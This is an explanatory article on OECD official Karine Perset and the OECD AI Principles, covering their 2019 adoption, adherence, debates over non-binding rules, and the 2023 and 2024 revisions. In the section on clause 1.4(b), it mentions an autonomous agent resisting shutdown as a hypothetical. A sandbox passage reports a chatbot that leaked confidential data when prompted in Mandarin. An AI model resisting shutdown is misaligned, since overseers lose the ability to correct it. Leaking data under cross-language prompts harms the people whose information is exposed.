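# Karine Perset and the OECD AI Principles: the 2019 adoption, the 2024 revision and the tracking of adherence

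## What the OECD AI Principles are and how they were written

The OECD AI Principles are ten points of guidance on artificial intelligence, five for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five for governments. Forty-two countries signed up to them in Paris on 22 May 2019. They were the first AI standard agreed between governments. A month later the G20, a forum of large economies, issued its own principles in almost the same wording. The OECD has since revised its text twice, in November 2023 and May 2024.

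The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body based in Paris with 38 member countries. Its governing Council can adopt several kinds of legal instrument, including Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The Principles are part of a Recommendation. The notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) define this type of instrument as "a political commitment" that adherents are expected to "do their best" to carry out. Adherents are OECD members and any non-members that have signed up. A government that ignores the Principles breaks no treaty, and the text includes no penalty or complaints procedure. The only formal follow-up is a periodic report from an OECD committee to the Council.

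Karine Perset, a Franco-American official, belongs to the OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, which prepares analysis and drafts but does not adopt standards. Earlier in her career she was counsellor to the OECD's director for science, technology and industry. She also advised the committee through which governments take part in ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. In 2019 she worked in the OECD's Digital Economy Policy Division. By 2023 she was head of the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the online hub for national AI policies, and in that role she opened the meeting summarised in the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). SCAI's *Karine Perset* (2025), a contributor page from a Singapore conference, gives her title in April 2025 as Acting Head of the AI and Emerging Digital Technologies Division. The OECD's undated *Karine Perset*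 profile lists her as the division's Deputy Head. She oversees a forum on emerging technologies, the Observatory and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that OECD members joined forces with in July 2024.

### The ten Principles as adopted in 2019

The Recommendation has two sections. Section 1 contains the values-based principles, and Section 2 contains the recommendations to governments. The table gives the 2019 headings, some of which the OECD later reworded.

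| Principle | Addressed to | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | All stakeholders | Steer AI towards benefits for people and the planet, such as lower inequality and protection of nature |
| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | AI actors | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as room for human decision |
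| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors | Let people know when they are dealing with AI, and enable those it harms to challenge the outcome |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | AI actors | Keep systems safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse, keep records that allow tracing, and manage risk throughout |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors | Answer for the proper functioning of systems and for respect of principles 1.1 to 1.4 |
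| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Governments | Consider long-term public funding and encourage private funding, including for open datasets |
| 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Governments | Develop infrastructure, and ways of sharing data and AI knowledge |
| 2.3 Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Governments | Consider controlled settings for trying out systems, and review the rules that apply to AI |
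| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Governments | Equip people with skills and ensure a fair transition for workers |
| 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Governments | Work together on the Principles, on technical standards and on comparable metrics |

The OECD's 2019 text defines "AI actors" as the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate the system. "Stakeholders" is a broader term that covers anyone AI affects, even indirectly. For example, a bank that buys a credit-scoring system is an AI actor, while an applicant the system rejects is a stakeholder.

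The Council calls on all AI actors to apply the five principles in Section 1, but companies cannot adhere to the Recommendation and so have made no commitment under it. Governments that adhere undertake to promote and implement those principles and to follow the five recommendations addressed to them in Section 2.

Much of the wording leaves room for judgement. Four of the five values-based principles call for what is "consistent with the state of art", usually with a reference to context, and governments "should consider" investing in research. There are no thresholds or deadlines for AI actors, so two adherents could treat the same system differently and both say they follow the text. The OECD wanted some of this looseness. Its background note describes a standard that governments can implement but that is flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field.

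### From a 2016 forum to a ministerial meeting

OECD slides from October 2019, among the *AISIS outcomes*, trace the principles to a meeting of G7 technology ministers in Japan in April 2016. The OECD's Jerry Sheehan later told the magazine Japan Spotlight that work began that year "with a good push from Japan". The OECD held a Technology Foresight Forum on AI in November 2016 and a conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", in October 2017. Neither event produced a standard, but both contributed to the analysis from which the OECD concluded that countries needed a stable international policy environment for AI.

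The formal process started in May 2018, when the Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to set up an expert group. The committee, which brings together government delegates, is now called the Digital Policy Committee. It asked the experts to "scope" principles that would foster trust in and adoption of AI, aiming for a draft Recommendation in 2019.

The group was called AIGO, a name the OECD has since reused for a permanent working party of governments. It met four times, in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019. The OECD lists 55 members, of whom 33 represented governments or the European Commission. Nine came from the bodies through which business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community advise the OECD, and the remaining 13 were invited experts, including Jack Clark of OpenAI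 and Verity Harding of DeepMind. Russia had two members, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had one each, and China and India had none.

Wonki Min, a vice-minister in South Korea's science ministry, chaired the group of experts. He also chaired the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which would receive the group's work.

Two subgroups handled the technical questions, one working on what AI is and the other on the lifecycle of an AI system, from design to operation. The experts' influence is easiest to trace on these two terms, because their paper, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, sets out an understanding of both and the Recommendation defines both. The OECD's descriptions of their influence on the rest of the Recommendation vary in strength. The paper's abstract says the group's work "informed" the draft. The website of the OECD's later expert network calls the group's proposal the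 basis for the Principles, and in its five-year review the OECD (2024) describes the experts as having led the work.

Outside groups also claim some of the credit for the principles. In *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, credited civil society with "a key role". EPIC had an interest in that account because its executive director, Marc Rotenberg, sat on the expert group.

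After Dubai, the work returned to governments. The committee drew on the experts' final document to draft a Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, about a month after the experts' last session. It then sent the draft to the Council. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 at a meeting chaired by Slovakia, with Canada and South Korea as vice-chairs. Their statement, the OECD's *Harnessing Digital Transition for Sustainable Development* (2019), lists the Recommendation first among the texts they adopted. The process took a year from the committee's decision to adoption, which is quick for an agreement among so many governments.

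### Perset's documented part

Perset is not listed among the expert group's 55 members or the further contributors whom the OECD thanks. This is as expected for a Secretariat official and does not mean that she took no part. On 10 October 2018, halfway between the group's first two meetings, she and her Secretariat colleague Nobuhisa Nishigata briefed a network of parliamentarians on the project (Perset and Nishigata, 2018, *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*).

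Their slides show the Principles in mid-draft, when the plan had three groups: general principles such as transparency and accountability, operational principles for designing and running AI, and principles for government policy. The adopted text has only two sections and no separate operational heading, though operational demands such as traceability and risk management ended up under principle 1.4. The slides also have a question mark after "OECD Council Recommendation on AI", so the legal form may still have been open in October 2018.

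According to the same presentation, national delegations nominated some members of the expert group, and the Secretariat, Perset's employer, invited others. There is no record of which official chose which expert.

Perset's clearest credit from 2019 is for *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a book the OECD published in June of that year. It surveys the technology, its economics and the policy questions around it. The acknowledgements list Perset, Nishigata and Aranda as the core authors and credit Perset with "overall editing and co-ordination". She worked under Anne Carblanc, who headed the division, and the directors Andrew Wyckoff and Dirk Pilat. The OECD developed the book and the Recommendation in parallel, under the same committee, and the authors thank the expert group for its contributions. The book is staff analysis, while the Recommendation is a text that governments negotiated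 and adopted.

The minutes of an early meeting of the follow-on expert network, held after the Principles were adopted, identify Perset and Nishigata only as "the OECD Secretariat" and record them explaining the meeting's aims. All of this is consistent with staff support for the process, but it does not establish that Perset wrote the Principles. Her public advocacy for them is better documented than her part in writing them. She may well have drafted passages, since drafting is part of a Secretariat's job, but the OECD's accounts do not name a drafter, and the committee and the Council decided on the text.

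### What the G20 took over

The Principles reached countries that had not adopted them at the OECD through Japan, which held the G20 presidency in 2019. Trade and digital ministers from all G20 members met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June, less than three weeks after the OECD vote. Their statement (G20, 2019) has an annex called "G20 AI Principles", which reproduces all ten of the OECD's points with changes only to spelling and punctuation.

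In the annex's opening sentence, however, the G20 "supports" Section 1 but "takes note of" Section 2, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The ministers thus backed the values for AI actors but not the recommendations to governments, the part that would have required something of the G20's own members.

The annex also omits the OECD's definitions, so it uses the term "AI actors" without explaining it. It leaves out the closing clauses of the OECD text too, in which the Council instructs its committee to monitor implementation and report within five years. A G20 country that supports the annex has not agreed to any such review.

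Later that month, the G20 leaders met in Osaka and issued a declaration in which they committed themselves to a "human-centered approach to AI" and said that they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles", which they described as drawn from the OECD Recommendation. The G20 principles were a separate document, and no country became an adherent to the OECD Recommendation by joining the declaration. "Welcome" expresses approval, which is weaker than a promise to act. The G20 Research Group, which catalogues summit commitments, puts the clause welcoming the principles in square brackets after the commitment to a human-centred approach, apparently to keep the two apart. In later documents, the OECD often describes the leaders as "endorsing" the principles, which is a little stronger than what the leaders wrote.

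The G20 strengthened its position in 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency. According to Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, the ministers supported both sections and each committed to advancing the principles "in accordance with national priorities". Supporting the principles through the G20 does not make a country an adherent to the Recommendation. China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa are G20 members, but none is among the adherents the OECD named in its 2024 review. China has supported the values in Section 1 only through the G20 statements.

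### How many governments adhere

The Principles had 42 adherents at adoption: the 36 countries that were then OECD members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (OECD, 2019). Colombia and Costa Rica have since become OECD members, which did not change the total. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine later signed up, bringing the number of countries to 46 by December 2023. Including the European Union, which the 2024 review lists separately, there were 47 adherents at the time of the May 2024 revision.

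The current number of adherents is less certain, but the best-supported count is 48: the 38 OECD members, nine other countries and the European Union. The OECD's overview page still listed 47 in August 2026, probably because nobody had updated it. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, which should bring the total to 48. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) described the kingdom as "among 10 non-OECD member states" that had joined. If those ten include the European Union, the total is 48; if they don't, one more country has joined and the total is 49.

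## How Perset explains and defends the Principles

A government that signs up to ten general points still has to decide how to act on them. Perset has addressed that problem in interviews, talks and blog posts since 2020. Her core answer has hardly changed, though her sense of what is urgent has changed more. She argues that governments should agree on values first, choose their own methods of acting on them, and keep the resulting rules compatible across borders.

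### A benchmark first, then experiments

In 2020 Perset spoke to Emerj, a research firm that runs a podcast on AI in business. The G20 had taken up the Principles the year before. In Emerj's *The Principles of AI Governance*, she calls this the beginning of a global "policy and ethical benchmark", because of the G20's geographic breadth and economic weight. Her remark that the G20 "adopted the same AI principles" omits that the ministers gave weaker backing to the half addressed to governments.

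A benchmark leaves open who should make which rules. Perset compared AI with environmental policy and taxation, where some problems need global governance and others don't. She said that systems with a local impact "will require local governance" and that those with a global impact will need a global response. Many systems have both kinds of impact. Emerj gives the example of a self-driving car sold worldwide, which has to learn to recognise kangaroos before it can drive in Australia. *Global Minds, Local Governance*, an essay in the Illinois Law Review, instead proposes global co-operation on basic principles and local governance of specific applications. This works better for the car because it divides up the rules rather than the systems. It is also closer to what the OECD does in practice.

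The next year the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, asked Perset about the dilemmas of drafting AI regulation. In its *Policy experiments are important to provide controlled and transparent AI systems*, she advised governments to "move slowly", partly for the sake of safety, because strict early rules can hold back inventions that make AI more trustworthy, such as tools for detecting bias. She wanted rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology, but she also wanted legal certainty, which she admitted was "a significant challenge". These aims conflict because a company cannot plan around a rule that changes easily.

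Her solution was for governments to experiment by running policies in "start-up mode", in which they try something, evaluate it, modify it, and then expand, shrink or abandon it depending on the results. The main tool for this is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator temporarily waives specific legal requirements for a firm and supervises it while it tests a product. Perset helped lead the drafting of the OECD's 2023 paper *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* (Muñoz Ferrandis, Perset and Yokomori). The paper reports that sandboxes in financial technology helped start-ups attract venture capital. It also warns that AI sandboxes need expertise, co-operation across disciplines, clear criteria for choosing participants, and attention to the effect on competition.

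Perset argued that controls on AI systems should rise with risk, contrasting a factory's predictive maintenance software with a video recommendation engine for children. For lower risks, "a voluntary ethical code without a hard compliance mechanism" could be enough. For higher risks, governments would need business standards with "clear disclosure and compliance mechanisms". She based this argument on a blog post by Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the UK's House of Lords and of the OECD's expert network, who had argued that risk-based regulation only works if someone can calibrate the risk.

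The OECD was building a framework for classifying AI systems to help with the calibration. It describes a system by the people and environment it affects, its economic context, its data, its model and its task. A regulator assessing the first of these would ask, for example, whether users can opt out or seek redress. The framework helps two regulators describe a system in the same terms, but they would still have to agree on where high risk begins.

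In 2021, Perset also declined to name a "best" national policy, saying it was too early. She suggested drawing ideas from Canada's questionnaire-style tool for assessing the impact of algorithms and from Japan's guidelines on using AI.

### Making national rules fit together

The emphasis had shifted by December 2022, when Perset's slides for the Lisbon Council think tank, *OECD & Trustworthy AI* (2022), described both "over- and under-regulation" as problematic. On the same slide, she called it urgent to make AI safeguards interoperable and said the window of opportunity for doing so was "now".

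Interoperable rules can differ from country to country, as long as a company can obey one set without breaking another and can reuse most of its compliance work. In her slides, Perset suggests a common sequence for managing risk: define the system and its context, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the whole process. If two countries build their rules on that sequence, a developer could assess a system once and adapt the assessment for the second country, even where the legal limits differ.

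In her next major interview, TechCrunch's *Karine Perset helps governments understand AI* (2 March 2024), she listed the gap between policymakers and technologists, the interoperability of rules and the tracking of AI incidents as the most pressing issues. She called interoperability "mission-critical". At the time, the European Union had just agreed on its AI Act, the United States had an executive order, and Brazil and Canada had bills before their legislatures. In 2021 she had counted over 600 national AI policies in the Observatory's database; by 2024 it held more than 1,000 initiatives.

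In the same interview she called the Principles a "guiding compass" for governments and "quite prescient" about issues that still mattered five years later. "Guiding compass" fits her general argument well, since a compass gives a direction without fixing the route. "Quite prescient" is an official's assessment of her own organisation's text, which the OECD revised two months after the interview.

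In September 2025 Kevin Werbach interviewed her about the OECD's work for his podcast, The Road to Accountable AI. According to the episode's notes, she argued that AI systems in different sectors run on common algorithms and therefore share risks, so countries without aligned safeguards may repeat one another's mistakes. This is a stronger case for co-ordination than the one in the Emerj interview, which relied on companies' need for predictable rules, because even a government with no interest in helping exporters has a reason to learn from failures abroad.

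Perset made experiments central to her argument again in March 2026, in an OECD post she wrote with her colleague Anna Pietikäinen after a webinar with officials and experts from seven countries. The post, *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, warns of "jurisdiction hopping", where firms seek the most permissive place to test, and concludes that interoperability between sandboxes is becoming "a governance necessity". Its best example is a Singapore-run pilot that paired 17 organisations deploying AI with 16 specialist testers from the US, the UK and Europe. In cross-border testing, one chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when prompted in Mandarin.

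Perset and Pietikäinen are more cautious about experiments than Perset was in 2021. They report that even South Korea, which has long experience with sandboxes, struggles to turn the results into better regulation, and that many regulators lack the technical staff to supervise complex systems. Their post also lists measuring the impact of sandboxes among the unsolved problems, whereas the "start-up" picture assumed that a government would know whether a trial had worked.

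Over these six years Perset went from urging caution about early regulation to pressing for co-ordination, but she did not become an advocate of faster lawmaking. Her statements after 2021 no longer advise moving slowly, probably because large economies had begun to regulate anyway. Her older and newer positions are in some tension, because if every country experiments in its own way, their rules drift apart and become harder to fit together. Her 2026 answer is to co-ordinate the experiments themselves, which leaves governments a little less free to choose their methods than she suggested at the start.

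### Can a non-binding text achieve more than a strict one?

The fullest defence of non-binding principles comes from the OECD Secretariat, not Perset. It appears in an unsigned 2024 post, *Evolving with innovation*, under the heading "Non-binding principles work for everyone". *Evolving with innovation* argues that countries differ in culture, economy and administrative capacity, so a text that each can adapt "at a manageable pace" suits more of them than a prescriptive one. General wording also remains applicable as technology changes. Binding rules come later, when governments adjust existing laws or pass new ones in line with the Principles. The post concedes that the Principles alone "cannot shape trustworthy AI" and that the outcome depends on how adherents interpret them.

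Most of this is plausible, but the claim that wide adoption "underscores their effectiveness" is weak. A text that requires little of its signatories is easy to sign, so one would expect a long list of adherents whether or not the text changed anything.

Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and visiting professor at the University of New South Wales, published the most detailed early criticism four days after ministers adopted the Recommendation. He had distilled 50 principles for responsible AI from a large collection of earlier documents. Clarke (2019) checked the OECD text against them, giving credit even for partial or weak matches, and found 20 of the 50. The European Commission's ethics guidelines, published a month before, matched 37. The 30 principles missing from the OECD text included audits of safeguards and a duty to avoid deceiving people.

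Clarke's criticisms of individual phrases are more damaging than the score. He points out that asking AI actors to "commit to" transparency is weaker than requiring them to deliver it. They should also provide "capacity for human determination", but a company could build in a means of human review and never use it. The recurring "state of art" qualifier lets an organisation use the inadequacy of its technology as an excuse. These objections concern the 2019 wording, parts of which the OECD later changed.

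The score is a weaker basis for judging the OECD's argument, because Clarke chose the list and counted each of its 50 items equally. The Commission's guidelines were also voluntary, so their higher score shows that a non-binding text can be more thorough. That is a criticism of the OECD's drafting, not of non-binding texts in general. Gasparotti (2019) compared the same two documents in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* and found no major difference between them, though the EU's was clearer and more detailed. Clarke saw one advantage in the OECD text, since the United States, which he regarded as an outlier on corporate responsibility, had signed it. The OECD defends roughly that trade, accepting a weaker text in exchange for a wider membership.

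The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. In another paper, Clarke writes that "guidelines in themselves achieve nothing". He wants formal obligations to comply, complaints processes, investigators with real powers, redress for victims, and sanctions. The Recommendation provides none of these. Other legal scholars agree on the main point. Cole (2024), in *AI Regulation and Governance*, sees an apparent consensus that ethics codes alone cannot manage the risks. The lawyer Marco Pasqua, writing in a series on soft law that ran from December 2025, considers enforcement the chief limitation. *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* argues that only binding law can prohibit abusive uses and give victims a remedy.

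The Principles' lack of binding force matters more in countries without binding AI law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats a "should" as enforceable only if the body that issued it has enforcement powers. By that test, every "should" in the Principles is unenforceable. The study found that half of the jurisdictions in its sample had no binding AI instrument of their own. France and Germany could rely on EU law, but Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Chile, all OECD members, had no binding instrument that covered general-purpose AI.

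One reply came from researchers at Arizona State University, on the OECD's blog. Their post, *Soft law 2.0*, reports a review of 634 non-binding AI programmes published by the end of 2019, including the OECD Principles. They defend such programmes as flexible and especially useful internationally, where legislation is less of an option, but they accept that many may never be put into practice without incentives and enforcement mechanisms. They propose building in both from the start. An insurer could make compliance a condition of cover, a funder could make it a condition of grants, and independent certification could put a company's reputation at stake. They cite the video game industry, which created its own age ratings to keep governments from stepping in. This example weakens the case for relying on soft law alone, because the publishers acted under the threat of binding law.

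Perset's answer to the enforcement problem relies on another OECD instrument. The OECD has long-standing guidelines on responsible business conduct for international companies, and governments that follow them appoint national contact points to mediate disputes. In her 2022 slides she recommended extending this system to AI, promising "high returns for minimal effort". She told TechCrunch in 2024 that the contact points would provide a "non-judiciary enforcement mechanism" through which people could seek remedies for harm from AI. The OECD has since published due diligence guidance for AI, which NOVA BHRE's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes as a useful tool for companies. This approach gives people somewhere to take a grievance, which the Principles do not. But mediation is much weaker than the investigations and sanctions on Clarke's list, so the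 word "enforcement" overstates it.

Non-binding texts can also have an effect because people can cite them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, says that international principles have "limited direct effect" but are influential in lobbying American officials, state lawmakers and companies. A campaigner can point out that the United States has endorsed a text under which AI systems should "function appropriately". Pasqua likewise sees soft law as a testing ground for later legislation. But his main example is the EU's AI Act, whose requirements he traces to the EU's own 2019 guidelines, not to the OECD Principles.

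The closest thing to a direct test of the OECD's case for a non-binding text is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), 18 countries and the European Union had signed it, but as of March 2026 it was not yet binding. The Recommendation had more than twice as many adherents on its first day, so the OECD's case holds up on speed and reach. Nobody can tell whether a political commitment among many governments changes more behaviour than a treaty among fewer until governments have applied the treaty for some time.

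## What the 2023 and 2024 revisions changed, and why

The OECD Council replaced the Recommendation's definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, and on 3 May 2024 ministers reworded all ten Principles without adding or dropping any. Both revisions were largely a response to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video. In its five-year review, the 2024 Report to Council, the OECD explained the second revision and judged the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" but in need of an update.

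### The new definition of an AI system

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system first because lawmakers elsewhere were about to settle theirs. In a post called *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*, the OECD says its members were already working on the five-year review when they agreed to update the definition "urgently". They wanted it to fit generative AI and to match the rules then taking shape in places including the European Union and Japan. The post adds that such alignment would reinforce the OECD's own "foundational position" in AI governance, so institutional interest also played a part.

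The Digital Policy Committee approved the draft on 16 October 2023 and the Council adopted it about three weeks later, with five edits.

| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers do not write down every objective; a chatbot acquires some from human text and feedback |
| Input | No mention | The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Rules and data, from people or machines, shape what a system does |
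| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" | Puts generative AI clearly within scope |
| Environment | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | Virtual environments are real too, and other international texts use "physical" |
| Variation between systems | Levels of autonomy | Levels of autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use, such as voice recognition that adapts to a speaker |

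The Digital Government Hub, an online library, lists this OECD (2023) post under Perset's name. This listing is the best evidence of her part in the 2023 revision, but it relates to explaining the definition, not drafting it. The post has a disclaimer that its opinions are the authors' own.

The OECD says that removing "human-defined" does not concede that machines set their own goals. It published an explanatory memorandum (OECD (2024)) in March 2024 and summarised it in a second post. The OECD's *What is AI?* states that objectives always trace back to a human, even when they are implicit. For instance, a self-driving car may have a rule to stop at red lights, though nobody has programmed it with the purpose of avoiding accidents. The link is looser with a language model, because the engineer may not know which objectives the training data contain. The definition leaves liability to each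 country by design.

Adaptiveness matters more to regulators because the safety checks a system passed may no longer hold if it changes after release. A regulator would need assurance about every future version under any data the system might encounter, which the OECD calls "a considerably more difficult problem" than checking a fixed system. Its partial remedy is to build automated tests into the adaptation process, so that a system certified as fair does not become biased later.

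### How the definition entered law

The definition has probably spread more widely than any other part of the Recommendation. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for people who write or use such definitions, groups almost every legal definition of AI into four families, one of which is the OECD's.

The EU's AI Act shares the core wording of the OECD's updated definition, but it describes a system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" (quoted in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*). The OECD had just dropped that phrase because readers could take it to mean that a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time. The 2024 Report to Council therefore slightly overstates the match in stating that the Act "adopted" the updated definition.

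The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, stayed closer to the OECD's definition in its treaty on AI, adopted on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). As quoted in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty's definition follows the OECD's main sentence, except that it says outputs "may" rather than "can" influence an environment. The treaty's drafters also used the OECD's simplified definition of an AI system's lifecycle, in a text they finished in mid-March 2024, about seven weeks before OECD ministers adopted that simplification.

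Legal scholars have found the definition hard to apply. In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) trace how the EU, under the OECD's influence, replaced a draft definition based on techniques with a functional test. They argue that the main criterion, whether a system can "infer how to generate outputs", is too vague to separate AI from the rule-based software that the AI Act excludes. Fairly simple software such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, can do serious harm, and a company might escape the Act by turning the results of a statistical analysis into fixed rules. They propose looking instead at how far people can control a system.

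Much of this problem arises from how the EU used the phrase. The OECD meant its definition to cover both simple and complex systems, whether they use hand-written knowledge or machine learning. It also warned that anyone applying the definition in a specific context might need extra criteria to narrow it. How a borderline system is classified matters little under a non-binding text, but under the AI Act it can determine whether a company has any legal obligations.

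A second criticism, which applies more directly to the OECD, is that successive versions of its definition compounded the confusion between an AI system and the model inside it. The Recommendation defines the system but not the model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, for which they screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They also found that most regulatory definitions derive from the OECD's work.

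The gap matters for laws that assign different duties to the two. In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that those remedies applied to the service, while the data may have remained in the model.

### Overriding a system that goes wrong

The most striking addition of 2024 is clause 1.4(b), under which there should be mechanisms to override a system, repair it or safely take it out of service if it risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". The 2019 text had no equivalent. Its nearest provisions were a general duty to manage risk and, under principle 1.2, a "capacity for human determination".

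The OECD justified the clause in paragraph 51 of its 2024 report by citing discussions of "humans losing control over AI systems". It described this as a key topic at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and expected it to return at later summits in South Korea and France.

The clause is broader than that origin suggests. "Undesired behaviour" could describe a warehouse robot that blocks a fire exit as well as an autonomous agent that resists shutdown. The clause does not specify who must find the behaviour undesired, and a system can do exactly what its operator wants while harming someone else. It also does not specify who must provide the mechanisms, whereas the misuse clause, 1.2(b), assigns its safeguards to "AI actors". The OECD's background note to the Recommendation describes the aim as intervention "by human interaction", but the clause omits those words, so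 an automatic cut-off could satisfy it.

### Misinformation, information integrity and misuse

Two additions concern false or misleading content. Under 1.2(a), respect for human rights and democratic values now includes "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI". (Disinformation is misinformation spread deliberately.) The OECD said it made the additions because synthetic content was becoming more realistic and convincing. It feared that people would use it to distort public debate and markets, incite violence or undermine elections and other democratic processes.

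The clause is slightly narrower than the concern behind it. It mentions only what AI amplifies, while the report discusses both the creation and the spread of false content. The maker of an image generator could say that its product created a fake photograph but didn't amplify anything.

Clause 1.4(c) calls for mechanisms to "bolster information integrity", meaning that people can get accurate, evidence-based information from a range of sources. The report focuses here on the effect on the public. A large volume of synthetic material can make reliable sources harder to find, even if no single falsehood does much damage. Because the clause is part of the principle on robustness, security and safety, damage to the supply of information counts as a safety problem as well as a matter of rights.

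Under the revised 1.2(b), AI actors should have safeguards against risks from uses outside a system's intended purpose and from intentional or unintentional misuse. The report's examples include criminals using a system for cyber-attacks or disinformation, and ordinary human error. This probably covers the image generator after all, if someone uses it to deceive. The Principles already dealt with "foreseeable use or misuse" in 1.4(a), but the new clause is not limited to what a developer could have foreseen. That is a demanding standard for a general-purpose model, because its users constantly find purposes that nobody planned.

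The same principle has a new heading, and this change has a documented link to Perset's own work. The 2019 heading was "Human-centred values and fairness". The new one keeps fairness and adds privacy, the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. To support naming privacy, paragraph 40 of the OECD report cites *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill, as evidence that the OECD had identified privacy as one of the main risks of generative AI. The principle's text already covered privacy, so the citation supports a change of emphasis. The report does not cite the paper for the clauses on misinformation or on overriding systems.

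### Accountability takes over traceability and risk management

Traceability means keeping records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system, so that someone can later work out why it produced a given output. In 2019, the duties to ensure traceability and manage risk were both part of principle 1.4, on safety. The 2024 revision moved them to principle 1.5, on accountability. The OECD explains that it did this because later work had shown both to be relevant to all five values-based principles and to every phase of a system's life. For instance, a bank's records of its credit-scoring data help it answer a complaint about discrimination as well as a question about security.

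Ministers also enlarged the risk management clause. The 2019 version listed privacy, digital security, safety and bias. The new one adds human rights in general, labour rights and intellectual property. Intellectual property had become a major subject of dispute once companies trained generative models on other people's work. "Bias" became "harmful bias" because the OECD wanted to target bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination rather than every statistical skew.

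AI actors should now also adopt "responsible business conduct" and, as appropriate, co-operate with their suppliers and users. According to the report, these include hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions. This change links the text of the Principles to the OECD's guidelines for international companies, whose complaints system Perset had proposed extending to AI in 2022. The report attributes the change partly to the thinking of an expert group on AI risk and accountability, which lists Perset as a member on her OECD profile. Her influence is plausible, but the OECD credits no individual with the idea.

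### The smaller changes

Most of the other edits clarify or extend existing text. The definition of the AI lifecycle now has one level of phases instead of two, though the OECD considers the substance unchanged. "AI knowledge" now includes knowing how to manage risks. Principle 1.1 now mentions environmental sustainability, which the OECD thought had become considerably more important since 2019. Principle 1.4(a) now covers unreasonable security risks as well as safety risks.

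The edits to principle 1.3, on transparency, have mixed effects. AI actors should now explain a system's capabilities and limitations. The 2019 text said that people harmed by a system should get "plain and easy-to-understand information" on its logic, so that they could challenge the result. Under the 2024 text, everyone affected should get such information, but only "where feasible and useful". People who have been harmed should still get information that lets them challenge the result, but the text no longer requires it to be plain.

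Among the recommendations to governments, 2.1 now encourages investment in open science and open-source tools, which the OECD regards as critical to AI's development so far. Recommendation 2.2 calls for an "inclusive" ecosystem and lists computing power among its parts. Under 2.4, governments should support displaced workers through social protection and use AI to improve public services. Recommendation 2.5 replaces "metrics" with "indicators", a term the OECD found clearer.

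The largest change in this half is to 2.3, under which governments should now co-operate "within and across jurisdictions" to make their rules interoperable. The OECD reasoned that the old heading, an "enabling policy environment", could refer to almost anything, and that compatible governance was at the core of its mandate. Perset had argued publicly for interoperability since at least 2022, and the 2024 text brought the Principles into line with her position.

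### How much the qualifiers take back

The new duties are conditional. Mechanisms to override a system should be in place "as appropriate", and mechanisms for information integrity "where technically feasible". Neither phrase appears in the paragraphs where the OECD argues for these clauses, so delegates may have added the conditions when drafting the clauses.

"As appropriate" is a sensible qualifier because the Principles apply to spam filters as well as to power grids, and a spam filter does not need an emergency stop. But the clause does not specify who decides. A company that finds an override expensive can conclude that its product does not need one, and no outside body is responsible for reviewing that conclusion.

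Still, the override clause has no exception for technical feasibility, so a developer that cannot stop its own system cannot use the difficulty as an excuse. The information integrity clause does have such an exception, so a provider with no reliable way of marking synthetic text could do nothing and still claim to follow the clause.

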